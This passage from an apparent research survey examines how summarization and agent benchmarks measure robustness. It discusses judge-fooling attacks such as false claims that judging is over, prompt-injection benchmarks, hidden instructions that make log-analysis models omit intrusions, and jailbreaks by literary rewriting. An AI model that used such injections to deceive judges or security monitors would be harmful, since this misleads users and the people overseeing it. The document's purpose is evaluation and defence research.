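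A longer document could make a model more or less vulnerable to alterations. Chen and colleagues found models for short texts more vulnerable and suggest that, in a longer text, a model can get the same information from other sentences. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the program could change one word in the short texts and about 35 in the long ones. A long contract might also state a crucial condition only once, so the model couldn't get it from another sentence. A test could distinguish these cases by recording how many times a document states each fact before editing one of the statements.

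Summarizing several documents raises the question of how to handle disagreements between them. Suppose three articles cover a minister's trial, and an attacker changes "convicted" to "cleared" in one of them. A good summary might follow the majority and mention the conflicting report. A summary with only the false verdict is clearly worse, but a faithfulness metric that accepts support from any document would give it a perfect score, because the altered article supports it.

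Thota and Nilizadeh tested sets of documents, but each set held only about 1,024 tokens, roughly the length of one CNN/Daily Mail article. Systems that search the web and summarize the results may read far more. Thota and Nilizadeh also edited only the first document in each set. An attacker who publishes a page usually doesn't know whether a system will read it first or last, so a realistic test would vary the edited document's position and report the average result. An attacker's page can also contain instructions to the model, which is a prompt injection and calls for different defences.

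### Is there a standard benchmark?

PertBench shows that the claim that no robustness benchmark includes summarization is too strong. It has 720 altered XSum items along with tests of other tasks. But each of the studies, including this one, lacks at least one of the five parts of a robustness benchmark, from the threat model to the scoring rule, or has only a weak version of it:

| Study | Documents | What changes | Missing or weak parts |
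|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Short and medium news | A few words | Human check covers only 100 altered texts; most scores rely on references |
| Thota and Nilizadeh | Small sets of news or science texts | Opening sentences or order | No human check of meaning reported; unclear rule for matching sentences |
| Askari and colleagues | News and Reddit posts | Sentences closest to the reference | No attacker; automatic check of meaning |
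| Shi and colleagues | BBC articles | Randomly chosen sentences | No attacker with a goal; automatic check of meaning; ROUGE only |
| Alotaibi and colleagues | Arabic news and privacy policies | Nothing, in the summarization test | No perturbation; judges disagree |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | News, medical papers, judgments | Nothing | No attacker or perturbation |

PertBench's main weakness is that it scores summaries with ROUGE, so a summary that reverses the main fact of an article could score higher than a correct summary that is worded differently. PertBench checked its edits by edit distance and an automatic similarity score, both of which averaged about 98% for the XSum articles. Changing "convicted" to "cleared" in a long article would hardly lower either number.

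PertBench's test items also depend on the model used to build the set. It keeps the full number of items only for the kinds of edit that lowered scores during construction. Two of the nine, adding stray characters and deleting words with little meaning, did not lower summarization scores, so the main XSum data leaves them out. A newer model might handle the remaining seven easily and fail on the other two, as with the items in AdvGLUE.

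These studies also lack recent models. The newest one they test on summarizing altered documents is GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. The results for BART are weak evidence about current systems, and even the chat models in the 2024 studies are several generations old. Testing whether the best models of 2026 still drop a sentence because of a few lookalike letters would take little work, since the edits already exist.

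Other summarization tests of this kind may exist, perhaps in papers on medicine, law or search, under names such as "faithfulness" or "consistency". PertBench, for example, is easy to miss because the paper that introduced it is mainly about generating instructions, and its title doesn't mention summaries. Chen and colleagues come closest to a full test. They altered documents and scored the summaries with QuestEval as well as ROUGE, but had people rate only 100 of the altered texts. None of these studies combines a human check of every altered document with a score for faithfulness to the source.

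## Language models as judges of the output

Testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, because word overlap can't show whether a summary is faithful and checking by hand is slow. Malin and colleagues found that, among automatic metrics, language models commonly agreed best with human ratings of faithfulness. Their definition of language-model metrics, though, includes small trained classifiers as well as chat models.

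A judge can give a summary a single grade, such as 7 out of 10. This takes little work, but a fluent summary that reverses a court's verdict may still earn a good grade for its style. A judge can also compare two summaries and pick the better one, though that one may still misrepresent the source. The order of the two can affect the choice, so testers usually run each pair in both orders.

The most detailed method is a checklist. A program splits the summary into claims, such as "the court convicted the minister" and "the fine was €2 million", and the judge decides whether the article supports each one. This shows where the errors are, but it misses omissions unless the tester also lists the facts the summary should contain.

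### Outputs written to fool the judge

An output can also contain text meant to influence the judge. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested such attacks on eight kinds of task: translation and summarization of both ordinary text and code, code generation, mathematics, logic and exam knowledge. The attacker could add anything to the output but could not change the judge's instructions or see the competing output.

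Eight of the 15 attacks follow a fixed recipe, such as falsely claiming that the judging is already over or inventing reasons for a high grade. The other seven repeatedly revise the output using the judge's scores or internal signals. The 12 judges include GPT-4o, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, general-purpose open models and models trained specifically for judging.

For grades, an attack on an item succeeds if

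(grade after − grade before) / 10 − (quality after − quality before) > 0

Quality here is an automatic score from 0 to 1 for similarity to a reference. Subtracting it is meant to discount attacks that really improve the text. But if the attack slightly lowers the similarity score and the judge's grade stays the same, the judge counts as fooled. One attack on Llama 3.1 8B slightly lowered its average grade for translations, yet had a success rate of 57%.

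For comparisons, the success rate is the share of verdicts in which the judge does not prefer the reference to the attacked output. As in the studies that altered articles, there is no baseline without an attack. If the judge already preferred the unattacked summary in 40% of pairs, an attack with no effect would have a 40% success rate.

The next table gives the published averages by task, in percent. The last two columns are averages of the detailed results for three fixed-recipe attacks on four small open judges.

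| Task | Items | Published average | Grades, three attacks | Comparisons, three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summarization | 20 | 74.0 | 83 | 76 |
| Text summarization | 20 | 69.6 | 90 | 72 |
| Code generation | 20 | 61.7 | 85 | 70 |
| Code translation | 30 | 44.9 | 76 | 53 |
| Machine translation | 30 | 35.3 | 78 | 44 |
| Mathematics, logic, exam knowledge | 68 | not given | 53–82 | 32–36 |

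The published averages are much closer to the comparison rates, so they probably describe comparisons. The paper also numbers code summarization and code generation in opposite orders in different places. The table uses the numbering that gives the same ranking in both sets of comparison figures, but the 74.0 and 61.7 may be swapped. The text summarization figure isn't affected.

Li and colleagues conclude that judges are easiest to fool on text tasks, where they can rely on surface qualities such as fluency. The comparison rates support this for summarization, but machine translation, also a text task, has the lowest of the five published averages. Because the baseline is missing, part of the gap between tasks could come from differences in reference quality between datasets.

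They also conclude that the same attacks work best for grades and comparisons, but one attack succeeded on every translation that Qwen 2.5 graded and in only 3% of its comparisons.

Attack success depended heavily on the judge's instructions. An attack that makes the judging appear to be over succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time with one common set of instructions and 96.25% with another. The team's optimised instructions cut this to 14.17%. For the judge Openchat-3.5, the text reports a drop to 6.11% from 20.08% and 23.06%, but the results table gives the two older figures as 2.08% and 3.06%. By the table's figures, the new instructions did worse.

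Defences helped less than their averages suggest. One method, which splits words into unusual pieces before the judge reads them, lowered the average attack success rate on translations to 16.7%, but the strongest fixed-recipe attack still worked every time. The best detector of tampered outputs was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing if clean and tampered outputs were equally common.

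### Correcting the measured rate

A judge also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it, and these change the measured effect of an attack on the summarizer. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of unfaithful summaries, so it detects 80% of them, and wrongly fails 5% of faithful ones. If 10% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, the measured failure rate is

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125

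Now someone alters the source documents, and the true failure rate rises to 30%:

0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.275

The true rate rose by 20 points and the measured rate by 15. The ratio of the measured rise to the true rise, 0.75, equals the judge's detection rate minus its false alarm rate, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is 10%, too low when it is 30%, and correct when it is 20%, because missed failures and false alarms are then equal in number.

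Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form that suits failure rates:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, (0.275 − 0.05) / 0.75 gives back the true 30%.

To use the formula, a tester needs the judge's error rates, which come from a calibration set of outputs that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out the resulting margin of error. If people label 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful summaries, the paper's variance formula gives the corrected 30% a margin of about 5 points either way, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of summaries.

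If 10% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, testers have to read about 1,000 to find 100 unfaithful ones. Those 1,000 labels would give the failure rate to within about 2 points without a judge. The judge saves work mainly if testers can reuse its error rates for other models and attacks, and even then it has to be accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

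*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checks agents carrying out transactions but recognises only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper argues that if such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put an upper limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels.

### When the judge's errors change

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same before and after the attack. But the judge reads the same altered article as the summarizer, and the alteration may mislead both. If the judge in the example detects only 50% of unfaithful summaries after the attack, the measured rate is 18.5%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 18% instead of the true 30%. If it detects only 25%, the measured rate is 11%, which is lower than before the attack, although the summarizer now produces three times as many unfaithful summaries.

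Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal between two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of a judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

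Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. The best results came from PPI++, a method that starts from people's labels for each model and uses the judge to refine them:

estimate = labelled accuracy + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor. This put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points, three times the true lead.

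A judge of faithfulness may make smaller errors than a judge of biology answers, because it can check the source instead of relying on knowledge of biology. But the calculation fails in the same way whenever the judge's errors differ between two sets of outputs, including clean and attacked ones. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference.

### Agreement with people and preference for familiar text

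*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that model judges and people agree on faithfulness. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, summarized documents from five datasets. The same five models and human raters then scored these summaries alongside ones written by people.

The human raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, and the language model judges did so in 70% to 95%. Both groups gave the human summaries higher scores for faithfulness and informativeness, while the models' summaries did relatively better on coherence.

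This agreement is about averages. A judge and a person could agree that one system is more faithful but disagree about which of its summaries contain errors, and a benchmark that counts failures requires agreement on individual outputs. The documents were also unaltered. Schwinn and colleagues are more sceptical, citing research in which judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing. Fiedler cites one of the same studies as finding accuracies from near chance to about 80%. A judge's accuracy evidently depends on the model and the task.

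Judges can also favour their own writing. Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that models give higher scores to text that resembles their own, so the team excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries. Including them reversed the ranking of human and model summaries for some models on some of the qualities judged.

Excluding a judge's own summaries may not remove the bias, because the five models write alike. They used a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than the human writers, so a judge may also favour another model's text because its style is familiar. Here the judges still preferred the human summaries. The bias should matter less when a test compares clean and attacked summaries from the same model, provided the attack doesn't change the model's style.

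### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to have people label a subset of each model's outputs, including some produced under attack. Testers can also use these labels to recheck the judge later, since companies may change the proprietary models that often serve as judges, as Schwinn and colleagues point out. Fiedler notes that testers can run a replacement judge on the same labelled outputs without new human work.

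Using several judges helps if their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three independent judges that each miss 20% of unfaithful summaries would miss only 10.4%. But in the biology test, a second judge made the same mistake as the first and put Gemma 11.5 points behind. Disagreement between judges, as among the five in Alotaibi and colleagues' Arabic tests, at least shows that something is wrong.

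The evidence for checking summaries claim by claim is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues used four such methods, and all of them scored the human summaries higher on average than the models', by 0.04 to 0.13. But these methods check claims against outside knowledge as well as the source, so they fail a summary that faithfully repeats a planted falsehood and pass a true statement that the article doesn't contain.

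Small errors also add up over a checklist. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, a faithful summary with ten claims has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one rejection. Researchers therefore can't use a judge's error rate per claim to correct a failure rate per summary. *Catching One in Five* warns of a similar mismatch in its own illustrative correction, which combines a detection rate for failure patterns with a failure rate for conversation turns.

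Some researchers now publish their judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares scientific reviews by people and by AI, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge correctly identified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching pairs, and the study reports its results with and without correcting for these errors. The correction barely changes a raw match rate of about 20%, but it would lower a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

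*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their task, counts the violations that a program can verify and uses a judge only for the remaining cases. It reports the verified count as a lower bound, a total that adds the judge's raw verdicts, and a corrected total as a further check.

### Are judges good enough for ranking?

A benchmark that only ranks models may not need their true failure rates. If a judge has the same detection and false alarm rates for every model, and its detection rate is higher than its false alarm rate, a model with a higher true failure rate will also have a higher expected measured rate. The judge's errors then shrink the expected gaps between models without changing their order.

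Liu and colleagues' results support this defence, since both people and model judges ranked the human-written summaries first. Lee and colleagues' results on Chatbot Arena are less reassuring. The judges' raw verdicts could produce a ranking that differed from the one based on people's votes, though the correction brought the two rankings closer together.

The main difficulty is ranking models whose scores are close. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were 0.3 points apart, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, with an interval that excluded a tie. The judge made this error even though its J values for the two models were not clearly different. On the biology questions, where the J values clearly differed, the raw verdicts misstated the gap by 17.5 points, so the judge could have ranked the two models correctly only if Gemma's lead had been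 larger than that.

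## Hidden instructions and harmful requests

Security benchmarks mainly score whether an attack succeeds, even when the model writes a page of text or carries out a series of actions. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes three benchmarks as mainly treating the result of an attack as a yes-or-no outcome.

Suppose an assistant is asked to summarize a news article about a minister's trial, and the article contains a hidden instruction to recommend a certain newspaper. The model passes the security test if it ignores the instruction, even if its summary wrongly reports that the court cleared the minister, and fails if it recommends the newspaper at the end of an accurate and complete summary.

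### Three benchmarks of prompt injection

None of the 18 benchmarks compared earlier has a summarization task, but two other prompt-injection benchmarks, both from 2023, do.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in the material a model is given to work with. The model either answers questions about emails, web pages, tables or program code, or summarizes news articles from XSum. The attacker can change this material but not the user's request. Some hidden instructions are meant to distract the model from its task, some to change its answer within the task, and others to achieve a specific harmful aim, such as promoting fake software. Yi and colleagues placed each instruction at the beginning, middle and end of the material. For summarization,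 combining 100 test articles, 75 instructions and three positions gives 22,500 prompts. The benchmark uses fixed rules, an LLM judge and a program that detects the answer's language to determine whether an attack succeeded.

The other is Open-Prompt-Injection, from Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. It has five classification tasks, grammar correction, and summarization of Gigaword news items. Each of the seven can be the user's task or the attacker's, which gives 49 combinations. A spam filter might receive a message that tells it to summarize another text instead. The main score measures how well the model does the attacker's task:

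attack success value = average of M( f(s ⊕ x̃), y )

Here s is the user's instruction, x̃ is the material with the attacker's text added, and ⊕ joins the two. The model's response is f(s ⊕ x̃), and y is the correct answer to the attacker's task. M is the usual metric for that task, which is accuracy for labels and ROUGE-1 for summaries.

AgentDojo tests agents, models that use tools such as an email account or a banking service. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings and paired every user task in a setting with every attacker goal there:

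(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

AgentDojo tests agents in an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. A program inspects the setting afterwards, for example to see whether the agent sent an email or transferred money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because a successful injection might take over the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having over 900 combinations, so results from different years may rest on different cases.

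### Is summarization easier to attack?

The BIPIA results suggest that it is. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column shows GPT-4 with a simple defence that puts the material in an earlier turn than the user's request and reminds the model not to follow instructions in the material.

| Task | Average of 25 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
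| Questions about emails | 7.3 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| Questions about web pages | 6.2 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Questions about tables | 7.7 | 34.7 | 29.7 |
| Summarization | 19.7 | 39.2 | 18.1 |
| Questions about code | 24.1 | 28.6 | 1.0 |

The code figures come from a different set of attacks, so only the four text tasks are comparable. Yi and colleagues think the layout of the prompt may explain why summarization does worst. In their other text tasks, the model reads the user's question last, after the material, but in the summarization prompt nothing follows the article. They also found that hidden instructions worked best at the end of the material.

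The defence gives some support to this explanation. Once the user's request came after the article, attacks on GPT-4's summaries succeeded less often than attacks on its answers about web pages or tables, though the reminder that the defence also added may have contributed. Results from Open-Prompt-Injection also support the explanation, because its prompts put the instruction before the material in all seven tasks and summarization was no easier to attack than the rest. Averaged over ten models, the attack success value was 0.62 for summarization and between 0.59 and 0.64 for the other six tasks. The high BIPIA figure is therefore probably due more to where developers put the request than to summarization itself.

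In Open-Prompt-Injection, the strongest attack scored 0.34 on average when the attacker's task was summarization and 0.89 when it was sentiment analysis. Most of this gap comes from the metric, though Liu and colleagues suspect that summarization is harder to inject. When they asked GPT-4 directly to summarize the attacker's texts, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.41. Under attack it was between 0.38 and 0.42, so GPT-4 did the attacker's task almost as well as if the user had requested it. A score of 0.4 is therefore near-total success for summarization, though it would be worse than guessing on a two-label task.

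They also report a matching rate, which compares the model's response under attack with its response to a direct request. For summaries, this metric again uses ROUGE-1 and has a similar problem.

### Web pages and uploaded files

Two studies from 2025 tested how models summarize the kind of material people give to chat models. For *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) made 141 web pages, such as news articles and product listings, and a copy of each with an instruction hidden from readers. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B IT summarized both versions. Verma and Yadav read the summaries and judged that the hidden instruction had influenced 41 of Llama's (29%) and 22 of Gemma's (16%).

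In their main example, the instruction made the model summarize a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate. The summary still described the reviews correctly. This rightly counts as a successful attack, since an outsider controlled the output. But the success rate doesn't show how many summaries misinformed the reader. Measuring that would require checking the summaries' claims against the page.

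The study also automatically scored how similar in meaning the clean and attacked summaries of each page were. The average was nearly the same for Llama (0.698) and Gemma (0.695), even though Llama followed the hidden instructions almost twice as often. Most pairs contained no successful attack, so the averages mainly reflect how much two summaries of the same page differ anyway. The manual count is therefore the only usable measure of the attack.

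The models received both the page's source code and its visible text. Giving a model only the visible text would keep out many of the hidden instructions, but the study didn't test how much protection this gives.

In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) uploaded Word files to seven chat services and made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary. Each file had one instruction planted in the middle, meant to make the service refuse the task, write an unrelated sentence, send the user to a website, or describe the document as outdated and useless.

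Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 4o resisted all four instructions, while Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four. The instruction to disparage the document worked on five of the seven services, more than any other. The redirection worked on four, and the refusal and the unrelated sentence on three each. The disparagement is also one of the hardest attacks to spot, because a negative summary looks like the service's own opinion, whereas a user would probably notice an unrelated sentence.

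These results are only a rough guide. Kimi's responses varied across identical tests, which a single pass-or-fail result can't show. Companies have also since replaced many of these models.

### A warning that disappears from the summary

The clearest comparison between labels and summaries comes from computer security. Some companies now use language models to read the logs of traffic to their systems. An attacker can write part of a log, because it stores what he sends. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether he could use this to hide an intrusion. They generated artificial log entries, including 120 malicious ones in each condition, planted an instruction in every malicious entry and gave the entries to GPT-4o-mini. The model had to label an entry, summarize it or recommend a response.

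For labels, an attack succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. For summaries, Pandey and Bhujang kept two counts. One covered only explicit benign labels. The other also covered summaries that left out the intrusion, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. These are the percentages without any defence:

| Kind of planted text | Wrong label in classification | Explicit wrong label in a summary | Any success in a summary |
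|---|---|---|---|
| Order to disregard earlier instructions | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| False claim of authority | 68 | 7 | 49 |
| Imitation of trusted text | 17 | 0 | 96 |
| Instruction disguised as encoded data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attacks imitated trusted text, a monitor that looked only for the word "benign" would have detected no successful attacks, although 96% of the summaries failed to convey the danger. A test designed for labels can therefore miss nearly all the failures when applied to free text.

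The contrast is slightly exaggerated, because the label count seems to have missed some labels. One summary that Pandey and Bhujang quote from a successful attack calls the entry routine traffic and adds that it "has been classified as benign". That is an explicit wrong label, but the published rate of such labels is 0% for this kind of attack, with or without a defence. A better counting program would have found at least some of the failures without having to judge what a summary omits.

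The study also didn't test malicious entries without planted text, so it doesn't directly measure how often GPT-4o-mini misses an intrusion on its own. The disguised instructions can substitute for that test because they had no effect on any task. The model never omitted or softened the intrusion in those summaries, so the 96% is very unlikely to come from ordinary oversights.

Without a defence, attacks succeeded on average 38% of the time on summarization and 21% on classification. Part of the difference could come from the broader definition of success used for summarization, but counting downgraded labels as successes in classification would have changed little, since attacks merely downgraded the label in fewer than 8% of cases. The ranking also depends on the attack, as false claims of authority worked better on classification (68%) than on summarization (49%).

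The strongest defence had the model choose between prepared sentences instead of writing free text. This reduced the average attack success rate on summaries to 16%, but attacks that imitated trusted text still worked on 38% of summaries, compared with 16% of labels under the same defence. Choosing a summary from a short list is close to choosing a label, so the form of the output can't fully explain the difference. These results come from one small model and artificial log entries.

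### Scoring the user's task as well

An attack can also ruin the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal, so a benchmark needs to score the two separately. AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks an agent completes when it isn't attacked, the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. In 2024, even the best models completed less than 66% of tasks when they weren't attacked, and most models lost another 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

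Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the middle figure in reverse, as

untargeted attack success rate = 1 − share of attacked cases completed

The name "untargeted attack success rate" is misleading for agents that often fail without an attack. If an agent completes 66% of its tasks normally and 50% under attack, its untargeted attack success rate is 50%, but the attack caused only 16 points of that, and the other 34 are ordinary failures.

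BIPIA and Open-Prompt-Injection measure performance on the user's task only when there is no attack. This shows whether a defence harms ordinary use, but not what happens to the summary of an article that contains a hidden instruction. Even on clean prompts, a loss of general ability may not show up in the score. Yi and colleagues retrained Vicuna-13B to ignore instructions in the material, using the datasets' own reference answers as examples. The success rate of attacks on its summaries fell from 20.5% to 0.6%, and its ROUGE score on clean prompts, which measures overlap with the reference answers, barely changed (0.613 before and 0.611 after). But its score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, fell from 5.2 to 1.7. Training on answers written by GPT-4 did much less harm (a score of 4.6).

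Defences can also reduce performance more on summarization than on classification. In Open-Prompt-Injection, all five methods meant to prevent injections lowered GPT-4's ROUGE-1 score for summarizing text without injections from 0.38 to between 0.22 and 0.24. Its accuracy on sentiment analysis was 0.96 without a defence and at least 0.92 with each method. Some of the methods add reminders to the prompt, which Liu and colleagues say GPT-4 treated as part of the article and summarized too.

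*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), which proposes a defence, does score the user's task on attacked BIPIA items. An LLM judge gives each answer 0 to 3 points:

| Points | Answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | Carries out the user's request fully and correctly |
| 2 | Correctly recognises that the material doesn't contain the answer |
| 1 | Carries out part of the request, or also responds to the hidden instruction |
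| 0 | Does something else entirely |

Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring quality under attack, but its scale mixes quality with security. A complete and accurate answer that also responds to the hidden instruction gets one point, the same as an answer that covers half of the request. Correctly recognising that the material is insufficient earns only two points, even if no better answer is possible.

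The same study counts successful attacks with another LLM judge, which is instructed to lean towards "success" when in doubt. A careful summary might usefully mention that the article contains a suspicious instruction, but a judge that counts any influence might record this as a successful attack. Its success rates also aren't comparable with those of Yi and colleagues, who used a different procedure.

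An agent shouldn't always ignore instructions in a document. To pay a bill in one AgentDojo task, the agent has to read a file to learn whom to pay and how much. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks, such as shopping. An agent that disregards everything it reads would be safe on a test with only malicious instructions but would fail on AgentDyn.

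### Detecting injections from the answer or the input

Some defences look for injections instead of trying to resist them. Open-Prompt-Injection includes one that checks whether the response is a valid answer to the user's request. For a spam filter, it would flag any response other than "spam" or "non-spam".

This check missed between 15% and 17% of attacks on the five classification tasks. Most of these misses probably occurred when the attacker's task was the same as the user's, because a spam filter that wrongly answers "non-spam" has still given a valid answer. Such cases make up 14% of combinations. On summarization and grammar correction, the check missed every attack, since almost any text could be a summary. A fixed list of labels makes it easier to detect a model's failures as well as to score its answers.

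Other detectors read the input, so they work the same way whatever form the output takes. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such detectors, a classification test in which each input either contains an injection or doesn't. The paper focuses on false alarms because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless inputs, its own detector found 65.3% of the injections, and the best earlier one found 9.4%.

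Even that false alarm rate may be too high for a large service. If one in 1,000 requests contained an injection, then out of a million requests the detector would catch 653 of the 1,000 attacks and wrongly flag 999 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so about 60% of its alarms would be false. Blocking a document also doesn't give the user the summary they wanted. Liu and colleagues point out that if an application blocks a document without recovering the clean text, the attacker has still stopped it from doing its job.

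### Harmful requests

HarmBench and JailbreakBench mainly record whether the model complied with each harmful request. *StepGuard* describes AgentHarm, a related benchmark that gives agents openly malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud, and checks whether the agents refuse or carry them out.

StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) takes more account of what the model writes. It gives refusals a score of zero and scores other answers higher the more specific and convincing they are. Unlike a yes-or-no score, this distinguishes a model that gives usable help from one that agrees to help but writes only generalities. It still measures how useful the answer would be to an attacker, not how well the model performs an ordinary task.

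Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style. They took requests from an existing safety benchmark, MLCommons AILuminate, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite them as literary or scholarly exercises in five styles. They sent the rewritten requests to 31 models. Three language models classified each answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote.

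The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14%. The paper also gives an overall figure of 55.75%, which can't include the originals because they would lower the average. Success rates for the five styles ranged from 37% to 65%. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on the rewritten requests, at 16.73%, followed by MiniMax's at 29.24%. OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen models were at around 42%, and several companies' models were above 65%.

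The increase is so large that errors by the judges are unlikely to explain all of it. The exact figures are less certain, because DeepSeek-V3.2 both rewrote the requests and served as one of the three judges, and the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, come from companies whose models were tested. Galisai and colleagues also describe no human check that each rewritten request still asked for the same thing as the original. A rewrite too vague to be dangerous would lower the success rate, while one that invited general discussion of the subject could raise it, because the judges also counted an answer as unsafe if it engaged positively with the request.

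The benchmark has models write interpretations, commentaries and translations, which a test of task quality might also include. But it doesn't score whether an interpretation is good. A refusal counts as safe, as does a poor analysis without harmful details.

Another benchmark, *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026), uses no attacks. It has a generator write test texts, measures the margin in the model's refusal scores (roughly how far the model is from complying), and derives a certificate of robustness from that margin. Li, Chen and Ho tested eight models on five topics, including ethics, safety and misuse. They report that their ranking agrees with one based on attacks from an earlier benchmark, TrustLLM, and takes a fifth to an eighth of the time. This agreement supports using the score to compare models, but not to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Because the score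 is based on refusals, it also wouldn't detect a model that answers harmless requests badly.

The task that accompanies a harmful text can also affect whether a model refuses. Fu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often summarized harmful documents that they refused to translate. A benchmark that counts every refusal as safe would score the refusals to translate as better, but a moderator or a journalist may have a good reason to want a summary of such a document. Deciding which response is correct requires a rule about what a safe summary may contain, which a check for refusals can't provide.

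### Attackers who adapt

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. They argue that a fixed set is unsatisfactory for prompt injection because it is easy to build a defence that stops only a particular attack. The wording of attacks mattered in their tests. Choosing the most effective of four general attacks for each case raised the success rate against GPT-4o by about ten points over the best single attack. The paper's introduction reports a success rate below 25% against the best agents, but a later table reports 45.8% for GPT-4o, one of the two most capable models in the test.

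Pandey and Bhujang's results show that attacks can also become outdated. Their simulated analyst, built from earlier published findings, predicted that orders to disregard previous instructions would work on 92% of log entries in classification. GPT-4o-mini followed none of them. A fixed test set of such orders would have given the model a perfect score, although false claims of authority succeeded against it 68% of the time.

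Nasr and colleagues showed with 12 published defences that attacks built for a particular defence can defeat it even if it looked strong on fixed test sets. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on attacks against language models should pursue simpler objectives that others can measure, reproduce and compare, because loosely defined goals make it hard to tell whether a defence is real progress.

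Checking for a single event fits that advice well. AgentDojo's test of whether money left an account is easy to repeat, and nobody has to interpret the result. The log study shows the risk of making the objective too simple, because its check for an explicit label was reproducible but missed almost everything. For a summary, a better simple objective would be to check for a few facts chosen in advance, such as the intrusion. These are still yes-or-no questions, but the answers depend on what the reader learns from the summary.

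A defence can miss the same attacks as the check. The most effective defence in the AgentDojo experiments has the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted material, so an agent that only needs to read emails has no way to send one. This defence cut the success rate of attacks to 7.5%. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues add that even stricter separation wouldn't stop an instruction that only changes what the agent reports, such as one in a hotel listing that makes the agent always recommend that hotel. The same is true of an attack on a summary, where the attacker needs the model to write something false or leave something out, without using any tool.
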